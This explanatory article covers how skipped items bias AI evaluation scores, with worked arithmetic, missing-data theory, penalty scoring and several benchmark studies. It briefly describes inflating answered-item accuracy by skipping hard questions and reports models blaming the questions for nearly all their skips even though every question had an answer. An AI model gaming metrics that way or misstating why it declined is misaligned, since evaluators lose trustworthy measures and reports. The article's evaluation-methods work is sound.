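# Selection bias when AI systems or human raters skip evaluation items

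## How skipping hard items raises a measured score

Selection bias is the error in a score that arises when the items used to compute it differ systematically from the items the evaluator set out to measure. An item is one question, output or task in an evaluation. In tests of AI systems, this bias often comes from skips, also called abstentions, which are missing answers or judgements on items the evaluator did offer. A language model may decline some exam questions, and a person marking model outputs as acceptable or unacceptable may leave the puzzling ones blank. Both tend to skip what they find hard, so an evaluator who averages only the completed items has in effect graded an easier test.

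Early work on the problem concerned machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents. C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when such a machine should reject a badly printed character rather than guess, and in 1970 how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. Economists met a similar problem with wages. Surveys record wages only for people who work, and people with poor wage offers are less likely to take a job, so recorded wages tend to overstate what the whole population could earn. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Bias As A Specification Error*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1979, treated this kind of selection as a flaw in the statistical model and proposed simple estimators to correct it.

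### One test, three accuracies

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 600 are easy and 400 are hard. A system answers 540 of the easy questions and gets 486 right. It answers 160 of the hard ones and gets 80 right. It skips the remaining 300 questions.

Its coverage, the share of offered items that it answered, is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Its answered-item accuracy, the share of those 700 that it got right, is 566 out of 700, or 80.9%. This is the figure that most often causes problems. It is usually called selective accuracy, but *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, calls it "reliable accuracy".

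If a skip counts as not correct, the score is the same 566 correct answers divided by all 1,000 questions, or 56.6%. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, scores this way so that a system cannot raise its apparent accuracy by skipping hard items.

Neither figure is what the system would have scored if it had answered everything. In a real evaluation nobody sees that score directly, but this test is invented, so we can also show how the system would have answered the items it skipped.

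| Questions | Offered | Answered | Right | Skipped | Would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 540 | 486 | 60 | 42 |
| Hard | 400 | 160 | 80 | 240 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 566 | 300 | 114 |

The system would have got 114 of its 300 skipped questions right, or 38.0%. Its full-answer accuracy is therefore (566 + 114) / 1,000, or 68.0%. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, call this the counterfactual score, which is a system's expected performance if it had not been able to abstain.

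The 80.9% score is accurate for the questions the system chose to answer, but it overstates how well the system does on the whole test by 12.9 percentage points.

### Where the 12.9 points come from

Write *c* for coverage, *A* for accuracy on answered items, *K* for accuracy on skipped items (what the system would have scored on them) and *F* for full-answer accuracy. Full-answer accuracy is an average of the two parts, each weighted by its size:

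F = cA + (1 − c)K

Subtracting both sides from *A* gives the gap:

A − F = A − cA − (1 − c)K = (1 − c)(A − K)

So the overstatement equals the share of items skipped times the difference in accuracy between answered and skipped items. For the invented test, that is 0.3 × (0.809 − 0.380) = 0.129.

The same arithmetic applies to human raters. If the evaluator is measuring the raters, a right answer is one that agrees with a reference judgement. If the raters are grading an AI system and skip some outputs, a good output takes the place of a right answer.

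Survey researchers call this formula nonresponse bias. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) notes that results become more vulnerable to it as fewer people respond, or as respondents and nonrespondents differ more. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) uses a New York Times and Siena College poll with a response rate of 1.4%, so the missing share is 0.986 and the estimate is off by almost the whole difference between the two groups. If support for a candidate were five points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, a candidate reported at 54.4% would actually have 49.5%.

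The gap is zero only when the system skips nothing or would have done equally well on what it skipped. Low coverage alone is therefore weak evidence of an inflated score. In a simulation by Choe and colleagues, one classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) abstained on 45% of its inputs, and its accuracy was 0.86 both on the inputs it answered and when it answered every input. A second classifier abstained on 38%, and its accuracy was 0.81 on the inputs it answered but 0.74 when it answered every input. Using the identity, these figures give an accuracy of about 0.63 on the inputs it skipped.

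For language models, too, the effect of skipping varies by task. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared models' accuracy when they had to answer every item with their accuracy on the items they chose to answer. One GPT model scored 22.3% on a hallucination task when it had to answer and 43.6% on the items it chose to answer. Its two scores were 68.4% and 68.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, and both were 74.0% on causal reasoning. The equal scores on causal reasoning could mean that the model skipped nothing or that the items it skipped were no harder for it than the rest. The comparison assumes that removing the option to abstain does not change the answers a model gives, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

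The gap can also be negative, for example when a safety filter makes a system refuse chemistry questions it would usually answer correctly. If the invented system could have answered 270 of its 300 skipped questions correctly, its full-answer accuracy would have been 83.6%, and the reported 80.9% would have been 2.7 points too low.

Good abstention produces a large positive gap, because the better a system is at picking out the items it would get wrong, the further *K* falls below *A*. A large gap therefore doesn't mean the system is badly built. Even a system that abstains well skips some items it would have answered correctly. Chow's 1970 paper, in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives a small example with two overlapping classes of pattern. A machine that must decide every case gets one eighth of them wrong. To eliminate those errors, it has to reject three eighths of all cases, two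 thirds of which it would have classified correctly. Its answered-item accuracy rises to 100%, while its full-answer accuracy stays at 87.5%.

### Three ways for answers to go missing

The identity is exact, but an evaluator cannot calculate it directly because *K* is the accuracy on answers that nobody saw. What the evaluator can infer about *K* depends on why the items are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing, and statisticians have since built on that paper to sort missing data into three kinds. Chawla and Karakoulas (2005), in *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data*, express the three kinds as probability statements, and their notation works here too. Let *x* be the features of an item that the evaluator can see, such as its subject or difficulty label, and let *s* be whether the answer would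 be right.

Answers are **missing completely at random** when skips are unrelated to anything about the items or the answers:

P(answered | x, s) = P(answered)

The answered items are then a random sample of the test, and *A* differs from *K* only by chance. This happens when a human rater receives items in random order and stops when the shift ends. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had language models fill in questionnaires and found 14% to 35% of answers missing, depending on the model. The missing answers showed no connection to particular questions, which the study took as support for this kind of missingness.

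Results lost to technical failures are not necessarily missing completely at random, although they look like the safest candidates for that category. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption when it simulates slow connections, rate limits and even some safety refusals. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models assess their own limits, tested whether its unreadable outputs and failed calls to models were related to features such as the model, the subject, the difficulty or the length of the response. The tests suggested that the losses were not completely random. A hard question might, for example, produce a long response that runs into a time limit. One set of experiments had lost 28% of its results to failed calls, and when the benchmark counted missing results as incorrect, its headline improvement shrank from 72.9%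 to 55.5%.

Answers are **missing at random** when skips depend only on features of the item that the evaluator can see:

P(answered | x, s) = P(answered | x)

The term "missing at random" can mislead, because the skips can be highly systematic. Choe and colleagues give an example with 100 inputs split evenly between two regions. A classifier answers all 50 inputs in the first region and gets every one right. In the second, it answers 10 inputs chosen by chance and gets 8 right; it would have got 32 of the other 40 right. Skipping therefore raises measured accuracy from 90% to 97%. But accuracy within the second region is 80% on both answered and skipped inputs, so an evaluator who knows which region each input came from can use the 10 answers to estimate accuracy on the 40 skips. The same pattern occurs when a rater paid per item skips long documents more often than short ones, but the skips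 among documents of equal length are unrelated to whether the rater's judgement would have been right.

Answers are **missing not at random** when skips depend on *s* even among items that look alike to the evaluator. The invented test is an example. The system was right on 90% of the easy questions it answered and would have been right on 70% of the easy questions it skipped. For hard questions, the figures are 50% and 30%. Something about the individual questions, beyond the labels "easy" and "hard", affected both which ones the system skipped and which ones it could answer correctly.

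Human raters often skip items for reasons that the recorded data don't capture. For example, a rater leaves one translation unscored because she can't tell whether it is faithful, but confidently scores another of the same length and subject. Chawla and Karakoulas illustrate the difference this makes with lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it has approved them. The missing outcomes are missing at random if a formula approves applicants on recorded variables alone, but they are likely to be missing not at random if a loan officer decides, because the officer may act on impressions that aren't in the file.

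An AI system can also be the rater. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one AI judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none on identical prompts. The study describes the missing verdicts as not missing at random, but strictly speaking, whether they are depends on what the evaluator records. If the judge refused medical texts only because they were medical, an evaluator who had labelled each item's subject could treat the verdicts as missing at random, but one without those labels could not. The recorded answers alone can't show whether verdicts are missing at random, because the two cases differ only in the answers that are missing.

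Choe and colleagues prove that if the test data are independent of the data that trained the classifier, abstentions are always missing at random given the whole input. This is because the classifier has not seen the correct label, so it can base its decision to abstain only on the input and on chance. But evaluators usually adjust for a few features rather than the complete text of a question, and given only those features, the skips may well depend on correctness. The proof also assumes that the classifier's prediction is fixed once the input is fixed. That assumption fails when a language model samples a line of reasoning and abstains because the reasoning went badly, since the same randomness then affects both the answer and the skip.

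### Positivity

Learning about skipped items from answered ones also requires some answered items of the same kind. The positivity condition is that every kind of item has some chance of being answered. Choe and colleagues use a formal version, which requires the probability of an answer to stay above some fixed positive number for every input.

The hypothetical system answered 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, so positivity holds for both kinds. If it had refused all 400 hard questions, the evaluator couldn't have told from its results on the easy ones whether it would have got all of the hard ones right or none.

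Whether every kind of item includes some answers depends on how finely the evaluator divides the items. Recording more about each item makes it more plausible that skipped answers are missing at random, because fewer unrecorded features could cause both the skip and the error. But it also divides the test into smaller groups, some of which may contain no answers. The extreme case is a system that answers only when its confidence exceeds 80%. An evaluator would want to adjust for confidence, but has no answers below 80% to learn from.

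## Choosing which accuracy to report

Evaluators often need to choose between two systems, and the three accuracies can lead to different choices. Suppose another system answers all 1,000 questions on the same invented test and gets 700 right. We can call this the answer-all system and the one that skipped 300 questions the selective system.

| | Selective system | Answer-all system |
|---|---|---|
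| Right | 566 | 700 |
| Wrong | 134 | 300 |
| Skipped | 300 | 0 |
| Answered-item accuracy | 80.9% | 70.0% |
| Share right of all items | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| Full-answer accuracy | 68.0% | 70.0% |

The selective system is well ahead on answered-item accuracy, well behind on the share of all items it gets right, and slightly behind on full-answer accuracy. All three figures are correct, and which one to use depends on what will happen to skipped items once the system is in use.

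### What happens to a skipped item

A question that a system skips may stay unanswered. For example, a study app may say it doesn't know the date of a treaty, and nobody follows up. If a wrong date would do no more harm than no date, the evaluator should use the share of all items answered correctly, and the system that answers every item is better. But a wrong answer usually does more harm than no answer, and in that case the score needs a penalty for errors.

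**A person takes it over.** A clinic might send every scan that the system declines to a radiologist. The clinic then cares about the combined accuracy of the system and the radiologist. If the radiologist gets a share *h* of the 300 skipped scans right, that accuracy is (566 + 300h) / 1,000, which passes 70% once *h* exceeds 44.7%. The evaluator has to measure *h* on the skipped scans, because a radiologist who is right on 95% of ordinary scans may do much worse on these. The evaluator should also report answered-item accuracy and coverage, so the clinic can judge how far to trust the answers nobody checks (80.9% are correct) and how much work is left for the radiologist (30% of scans). The same applies when a senior rater judges the items that a junior rater left blank.

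Full-answer accuracy is the right score when the system will have to answer every item, for example because the company plans to remove the option to skip or because its software needs a label for each item. The answer-all system scores two points higher on this measure. Full-answer accuracy is also the hardest score to get, because nobody saw how the system would have answered the items it skipped.

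The choice can greatly change a model's score and rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, had filters that flagged many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged questions went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored the model both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

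The higher score is the accuracy that app users got, and the lower score is the accuracy that developers got with the fallback off. Neither score shows how accurate Fable 5 would be if it answered every question itself, which Vals AI could have measured only with the filters removed.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The usual way to account for the harm of errors is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for a skip and minus *L* points for a wrong one. The selective system then scores 566 − 134*L* and the answer-all system 700 − 300*L*. They tie when 166*L* = 134, or *L* ≈ 0.81. At *L* = 0.5 the answer-all system leads 550 to 499. At *L* = 1 the selective system leads 432 to 400, and at *L* = 3 it leads 164 to −200.

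*L* should depend on the intended use. If a correct label saves an engineer ten minutes and a wrong one takes twenty minutes to find and fix, *L* is 2.

The penalty also determines when a system ought to answer. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q)L on average, and skipping earns zero. Answering is therefore better when

q − (1 − q)L > 0, or q > L / (1 + L)

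The answering threshold is p = L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

The two invented systems tie when the threshold is 44.7%, the same figure the radiologist had to beat. They match because the answer-all system gives 300 more answers than the selective system and ends up with 134 more right and 166 more wrong. On balance, the extra answers are right 44.7% of the time, so they are worth having only if the threshold is lower.

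### Two scores that are easy to inflate

Many evaluators avoid choosing a penalty and publish a plain accuracy instead. But a developer can raise either of the two easily computed accuracies without improving the system.

A system can raise its answered-item accuracy by answering fewer questions. If the selective system had declined all 400 hard questions, it would have been right on 486 of 540 answers, or 90.0%. Its score would have risen by nine points, but its users would have lost 80 right answers. A system that answers only one question and gets it right scores 100%. Answered-item accuracy therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it.

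The share of all items answered correctly goes up when a system guesses. If the selective system had guessed on the 300 questions it skipped, it would have got 114 right and raised its score from 56.6% to 68.0%. It would also have given 186 more wrong answers, which this score counts the same as skips. If the questions had four options each, even random picks on those 300 would add about 75 right answers and bring the score to 64.1%.

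*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves that when answers are graded simply right or wrong and a skip earns nothing, skipping is never the best choice, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains factual errors. They argue that such scores help to keep models guessing, since developers choose models partly on them.

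The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, reverses when wrong answers are penalized. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and skipped the rest. o4-mini skipped almost nothing and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on the share of all items answered correctly, although it made more than three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, deducting more than about 0.08 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

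### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Human exams and machine classification have long used penalties for wrong answers. But evaluators of AI systems have usually applied them only when computing scores, so the model has no information about the penalty when it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, a prompt might include the rule that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0.

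The prompt can also offer a reward for skipping. Scores of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer create the same incentives as a penalty of 3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. In general, a penalty of *L* is equivalent to a reward of L / (1 + L) for skipping, which equals the answering threshold.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the right amount of skipping depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could hurt someone. If the penalty for a wrong answer isn't stated, a model has to guess it, and its score partly reflects that guess. Stating the penalty lets a good model guess when there is none and skip questions it is unsure about when there is one. When both OpenAI models were told that only right answers would count and that they should make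 their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable mainly because it skipped more questions.

They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and skips it if the answers disagree. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without a stated scoring rule, the method lowered the share of questions answered correctly for all four models, so a developer judging by that number would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro's share fell from 0.71 to 0.61, though its score with an error penalty of 1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. With the rule stated, the method improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

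The result at zero is weaker evidence than the others because the gain there comes from a different method. The method behind the other results works by skipping, so it can't be used with a model told never to skip. For that case, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

The main objection to open rubrics, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. An open-rubric score shows what a model does when it is told the penalty for a wrong answer, assuming it can follow such an instruction. That suits a company that writes the instructions for its own product. For a general chatbot, an evaluator learns more by leaving the penalty out of the prompt and applying a sensible one when scoring.

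### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, a prominent leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall and penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The original prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but does not specify how much better.

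A grading model sorts the responses into right (*c*), partly right (*p*), wrong (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The benchmark then reports three figures:

- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all items that a model answers correctly. The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, is penalty scoring with L = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5.

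The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. For the selective system it is 134 / 434, or 30.9%, although only 19.1% of its answers were wrong. For the answer-all system it is 300 / 300, or 100%. A system that answered all 1,000 questions and got 990 right would also have a hallucination rate of 100%, provided that none of its other ten answers was partly right.

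In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Since it failed to get 21% right, its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrong, must be roughly 57%. It can have the best net score despite this high rate because the rate applies to only 21% of the questions.

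Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A small model can do well here even if it can answer very few questions correctly, because the rate depends on whether it declines the rest.

A system's net score can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when unsure. If the selective system in the invented test answered another 100 questions and got 60 right, its net score would rise from 43.2 to 45.2, and its hallucination rate would rise from 30.9% to 46.5%.

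Artificial Analysis uses both kinds of figure in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that declined every question would score 5 of these 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half right.

### Ranking systems at several penalties

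A leaderboard's users differ widely in how much a wrong answer harms them, so any single penalty will be unsuitable for many of them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, September 2026) proposes that leaderboards rank models at a range of thresholds and print each model's skip rate beside its score. Readers could then look up the ranking at the threshold that fits their own use. The range covers every reasonable scoring rule, because any rule that ranks a right answer above a skip, and a skip no lower than a wrong answer, is equivalent to one threshold between 0 and 1.

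Ravikumar tried this on published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The results are too old to show what current models know, but they show how much the ranking can change. Four of the eight are below, with scores in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Score at L = 1 (rank) | Score at L = 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
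| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |

Claude 3 Sonnet moves into first place at a penalty of 2 even though it got fewer than 6% of the questions right. All eight systems have negative scores at both penalties, so a system that never answered would beat them all. A system scores above zero only when its accuracy on the items it answers is above the threshold, and the highest such accuracy among the eight was 47.0%.

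For the invented test, the answer-all system is best up to a threshold of 44.7%, and the selective system is best from there to 80.9%. Above 80.9%, it is better to use neither. That upper limit is the selective system's accuracy on the items it answered, so answered-item accuracy is useful for finding the highest threshold at which a system is still worth consulting.

This method rescores a model's existing answers under different penalties for errors. A model might have skipped more items if it had known that each error would lose 2 points, so the ranking shows how well its usual behaviour would suit different users. To measure how well it can adapt, an evaluator would have to rerun the test with each penalty stated in the prompt.

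### Giving credit for a good skip

Penalty scoring gives every skip zero points, whether the answer would have been right or wrong. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, take a different view. They treat skipping as a decision that can itself be right or wrong, and give credit for skipping an item the system would have got wrong. Their "classification quality" is

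Q = (right answers given + wrong answers avoided) / all items

The selective system answered 566 items correctly and skipped 186 that it would have got wrong, so its *Q* is 75.2%. The answer-all system skipped none, so its *Q* is 70.0%, the same as its accuracy. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), by the same three researchers, explains that a system with a given *Q* makes as many correct decisions as a system that never skips and has that accuracy. The selective system is 5.2 points better on *Q* but 13.4 points worse on the share of all items answered correctly.

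*Q* works well for its original purpose, comparing rules for when a given classifier should skip. The classifier's underlying answers are the same under every rule, so ranking the rules by *Q* gives the same order as penalty scoring with L = 1. At that penalty, replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowers the score by two points and replacing it with a skip lowers it by one, so a skip is half as bad as an error. Condessa and colleagues give an adjustment for other ratios. If a skip is ρ times as bad as an error, the rule that skips more is better when its *Q* minus the other rule's *Q* is greater than (2ρ − 1) times the extra share of items it skips.

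*Q* is less suitable for comparing different systems, because a system that knows less has more wrong answers to avoid. A system that would get every question wrong and skips them all has a perfect *Q* of 100% but is useless. The invented systems show a milder version of this problem. The selective system leads by 3.2 points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1, and by 5.2 points on *Q*. The extra 2 points arise only because the selective system would have got 320 questions wrong if it had answered everything, compared with 300 for the answer-all system.

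*Q* also depends on the unseen answers to skipped items. An evaluator can retrieve these answers from a classifier that picks a label before deciding whether to withhold it, but a language model that declines a question may never have produced an answer to grade.

*Q* is a good guide for a developer deciding when a given system should skip, provided that an error is about twice as bad as a skip. A penalty score is better for a buyer choosing between systems, because a skipped item is worth the same to the buyer whatever the hidden answer would have been.

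## Finding out whether an AI system skips the items it would get wrong

The invented test came with the answers to its skipped questions. In a real evaluation those answers are missing, but the evaluator can often get a good idea of them by putting the skipped questions to the system again and requiring an answer. This second round is a forced-answer follow-up. The whole procedure has four steps:

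1. Decide which replies count as skips, before looking at any scores.
2. Record each skip by type.
3. Ask again for a best answer on the skipped items.
4. Compare accuracy on skipped and answered items, overall and within each kind of item.

On the invented test, a follow-up that worked perfectly would return 114 right answers to the 300 skipped questions, or 38.0%, against 80.9% on the answered ones. The gap is 42.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37 to 49, so chance can't explain it. The difficulty labels don't fully explain it either, since a 20-point gap remains among both the easy and the hard questions. The follow-up therefore shows that the skips are missing not at random given difficulty, which couldn't be established from the original answers alone. If asking all 300 questions again would cost too much, a random subsample of them is enough.

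### Deciding what counts as a skip

Many replies are harder to classify as an answer or a skip than "I don't know" is. A model asked which club a footballer played for may write three sentences about his career without naming a club. It may also express doubt and then name one anyway, or reach its token limit before answering.

How an evaluator codes such replies can greatly change the score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a scoring rule of the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed. Moon used a grading model to classify each full reply by whether it attempted an answer, and separately searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure". The grading model classified about 20% of replies as skips, and more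 than a third of those had no such phrase in the first sentence.

For OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the grading model and the phrase search disagreed on 207 of 1,000 replies. With an error penalty of 3, OLMo scored −0.234 points per question under the grading model and −0.543 under the phrase search. The two methods also differ slightly in which answers they grade, but Moon attributes 0.273 of the 0.309-point difference to how they code skips. Most of that comes from 143 replies that the grading model counted as skips and the phrase search counted as answers. OLMo's best guesses on those questions were right only 18% of the time, so counting them as answers adds many heavily penalized errors. For another model in the study, the grading model counted 20% of replies as skips and the phrase search counted 1%.

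Replies cut off by the token limit cause a similar problem. About 11% of OLMo 3's replies were cut off, and its score would be −0.14 if all of those counted as skips and −0.48 if all counted as errors. An unfinished checkpoint of SmolLM3 had a positive score, unlike any of the 12 main checkpoints. It hit the limit on 99% of its replies, and the grading model counted many of the fragments as skips.

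On 240 randomly chosen replies, the grading model matched hand-checked labels 97.1% of the time and the phrase search 83.8%. A grading model is therefore the better choice for replies written in prose, as long as someone checks a sample by hand.

Skips also need sorting by type, because they call for different follow-ups:

| Type | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Declared skip | "I don't know" | Ask for a best answer |
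| Undeclared skip | Discusses the topic but gives no answer | Ask for a best answer |
| Refusal | A safety filter blocks the question | Count separately; asking again may not get past the filter |
| Cut-off reply | Reaches the token limit | Rerun with a higher limit |
| Technical failure | Failed call or unreadable output | Rerun with the same prompt |

### A follow-up on true/false questions

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran a forced-answer follow-up on logic questions. They used 500 questions each from FLD, a dataset of computer-generated deduction puzzles, and FOLIO, a dataset of problems in natural language. Half of the statements were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was never the right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite first chose between "True" and "False", then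 answered the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option. Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions that a model had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option.

When the models could skip questions, they skipped 34.5% on average, and the share of all questions they answered correctly fell by 19.8 points. When they had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got about 66% right, with a range of 52.5% to 83.4% depending on the model and dataset.

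Ling and colleagues present this as a loss of accuracy, because they divide right answers by all items. An evaluator who divided by answered items would have seen a gain. On FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 53.0% of all items right while skipping 42.4%, so it was right on 53.0 / 57.6, or 92.0%, of the items it answered. It scored 78.4% when it had to answer everything. The published figures allow the same calculation for every model:

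| Dataset and model | Skipped | Right, of all items | Right, of answered items | Right when it had to answer all | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4% | 53.0% | 92.0% | 78.4% | 13.6 |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 69.4% | 23.2% | 75.8% | 61.9% | 13.9 |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.6% | 54.1% | 88.1% | 76.5% | 11.6 |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.4% | 75.4% | 93.5% | 87.0% | 6.5 |
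| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 22.2% | 72.0% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 8.3 |
| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 88.0% | 5.6 |

GPT-5.4-nano skipped far more of FLD than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, but accuracy on answered items overstates the two models' overall accuracy by about the same amount. This is because, judging by the two runs, GPT-5.4-nano was only about 20 points less accurate on the items it skipped than on those it answered, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 32 points less accurate.

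The 66% overstates how many of the skipped items the model knew, because random guessing gets 50% on true/false questions. If a model either knows the answer to a skipped item or guesses at random, the share it knows is 2 × 0.66 − 1, or about 32%. On FLD, GPT-5.4-nano got 52.5% of its skipped items right, which implies that it knew only about 5% of them. Although it skipped many items there, most of those skips were sensible.

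### Skips that depend on both the item and the prompt

The models in this experiment tended to skip questions they found hard. They were right on roughly 91% of the questions they answered and 66% of those they skipped, and they skipped more often as the number of reasoning steps increased. On a separate set of questions whose right answer was "Unknown", they chose it 85.1% of the time. The skips were also fairly consistent. When Ling and colleagues repeated the skipped questions three times with the option available, the models skipped 66.1% of them all three times, compared with about 8% if each skip were independent.

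But the prompt had a large effect too. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the skip rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to four-option multiple-choice questions produced skip rates of at most 7.4%, while even FLD puzzles that needed only one to three steps could have skip rates above 20%.

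These findings are compatible if the prompt mainly affects how many items a model skips, and difficulty mainly affects which ones. Moon's results fit this account well. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the mean skip rate from 20% to 91% when the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, and from 4% to 54% when it had no scoring rule. The few questions that the models still answered were ones they knew unusually well. At the 91% skip rate, each checkpoint answered about 45 of 500 questions on average. When told never to abstain, the checkpoints got 85% of those questions right, compared with 47% of all 500. An evaluator could therefore have raised answered-item accuracy by 38 points by adding that line.

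The line both names a way to skip and restricts the form of the reply. Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects, but naming the skip seems to matter more. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered the skip rate to 9%, while plain permission to say "I don't know" raised it to 55%.

Raising the stated threshold, which is meant to make a model skip more when errors carry a larger penalty, did not make models skip more. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered the mean skip rate by 0.8 points. That rate was already 93% at the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise. Without the line, the rate had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points. A high skip rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the scoring rule.

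This may matter less for the strongest systems. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested skipped more as the threshold rose. Ling and colleagues found that in the Gemma family, instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) made small models much more likely to choose "Unknown" but had little effect on the largest ones. An evaluator should still use the same skip instruction for every system in a comparison and publish its exact wording.

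Asking a model why it skipped a question doesn't help much. Ling and colleagues asked models whether the reason was their own ability or the question itself. The models gave the question as the reason for 94.6% to 100% of their skips, even though every one of those questions had an answer.

### Measuring whether skips fall on wrong answers

Once every item has an answer, voluntary or forced, an evaluator can treat each skip as a prediction that the answer would be wrong and check how good the predictions are. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, do this with a two-stage protocol. In the first stage the model answers or says "I don't know". In the second it gives a best guess for each question it skipped. The protocol yields two rates:

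- **Error capture** is the share of all wrong answers, voluntary and forced, that the model had skipped.
- **Correct-answer retention** is the share of all right answers that it had given voluntarily.

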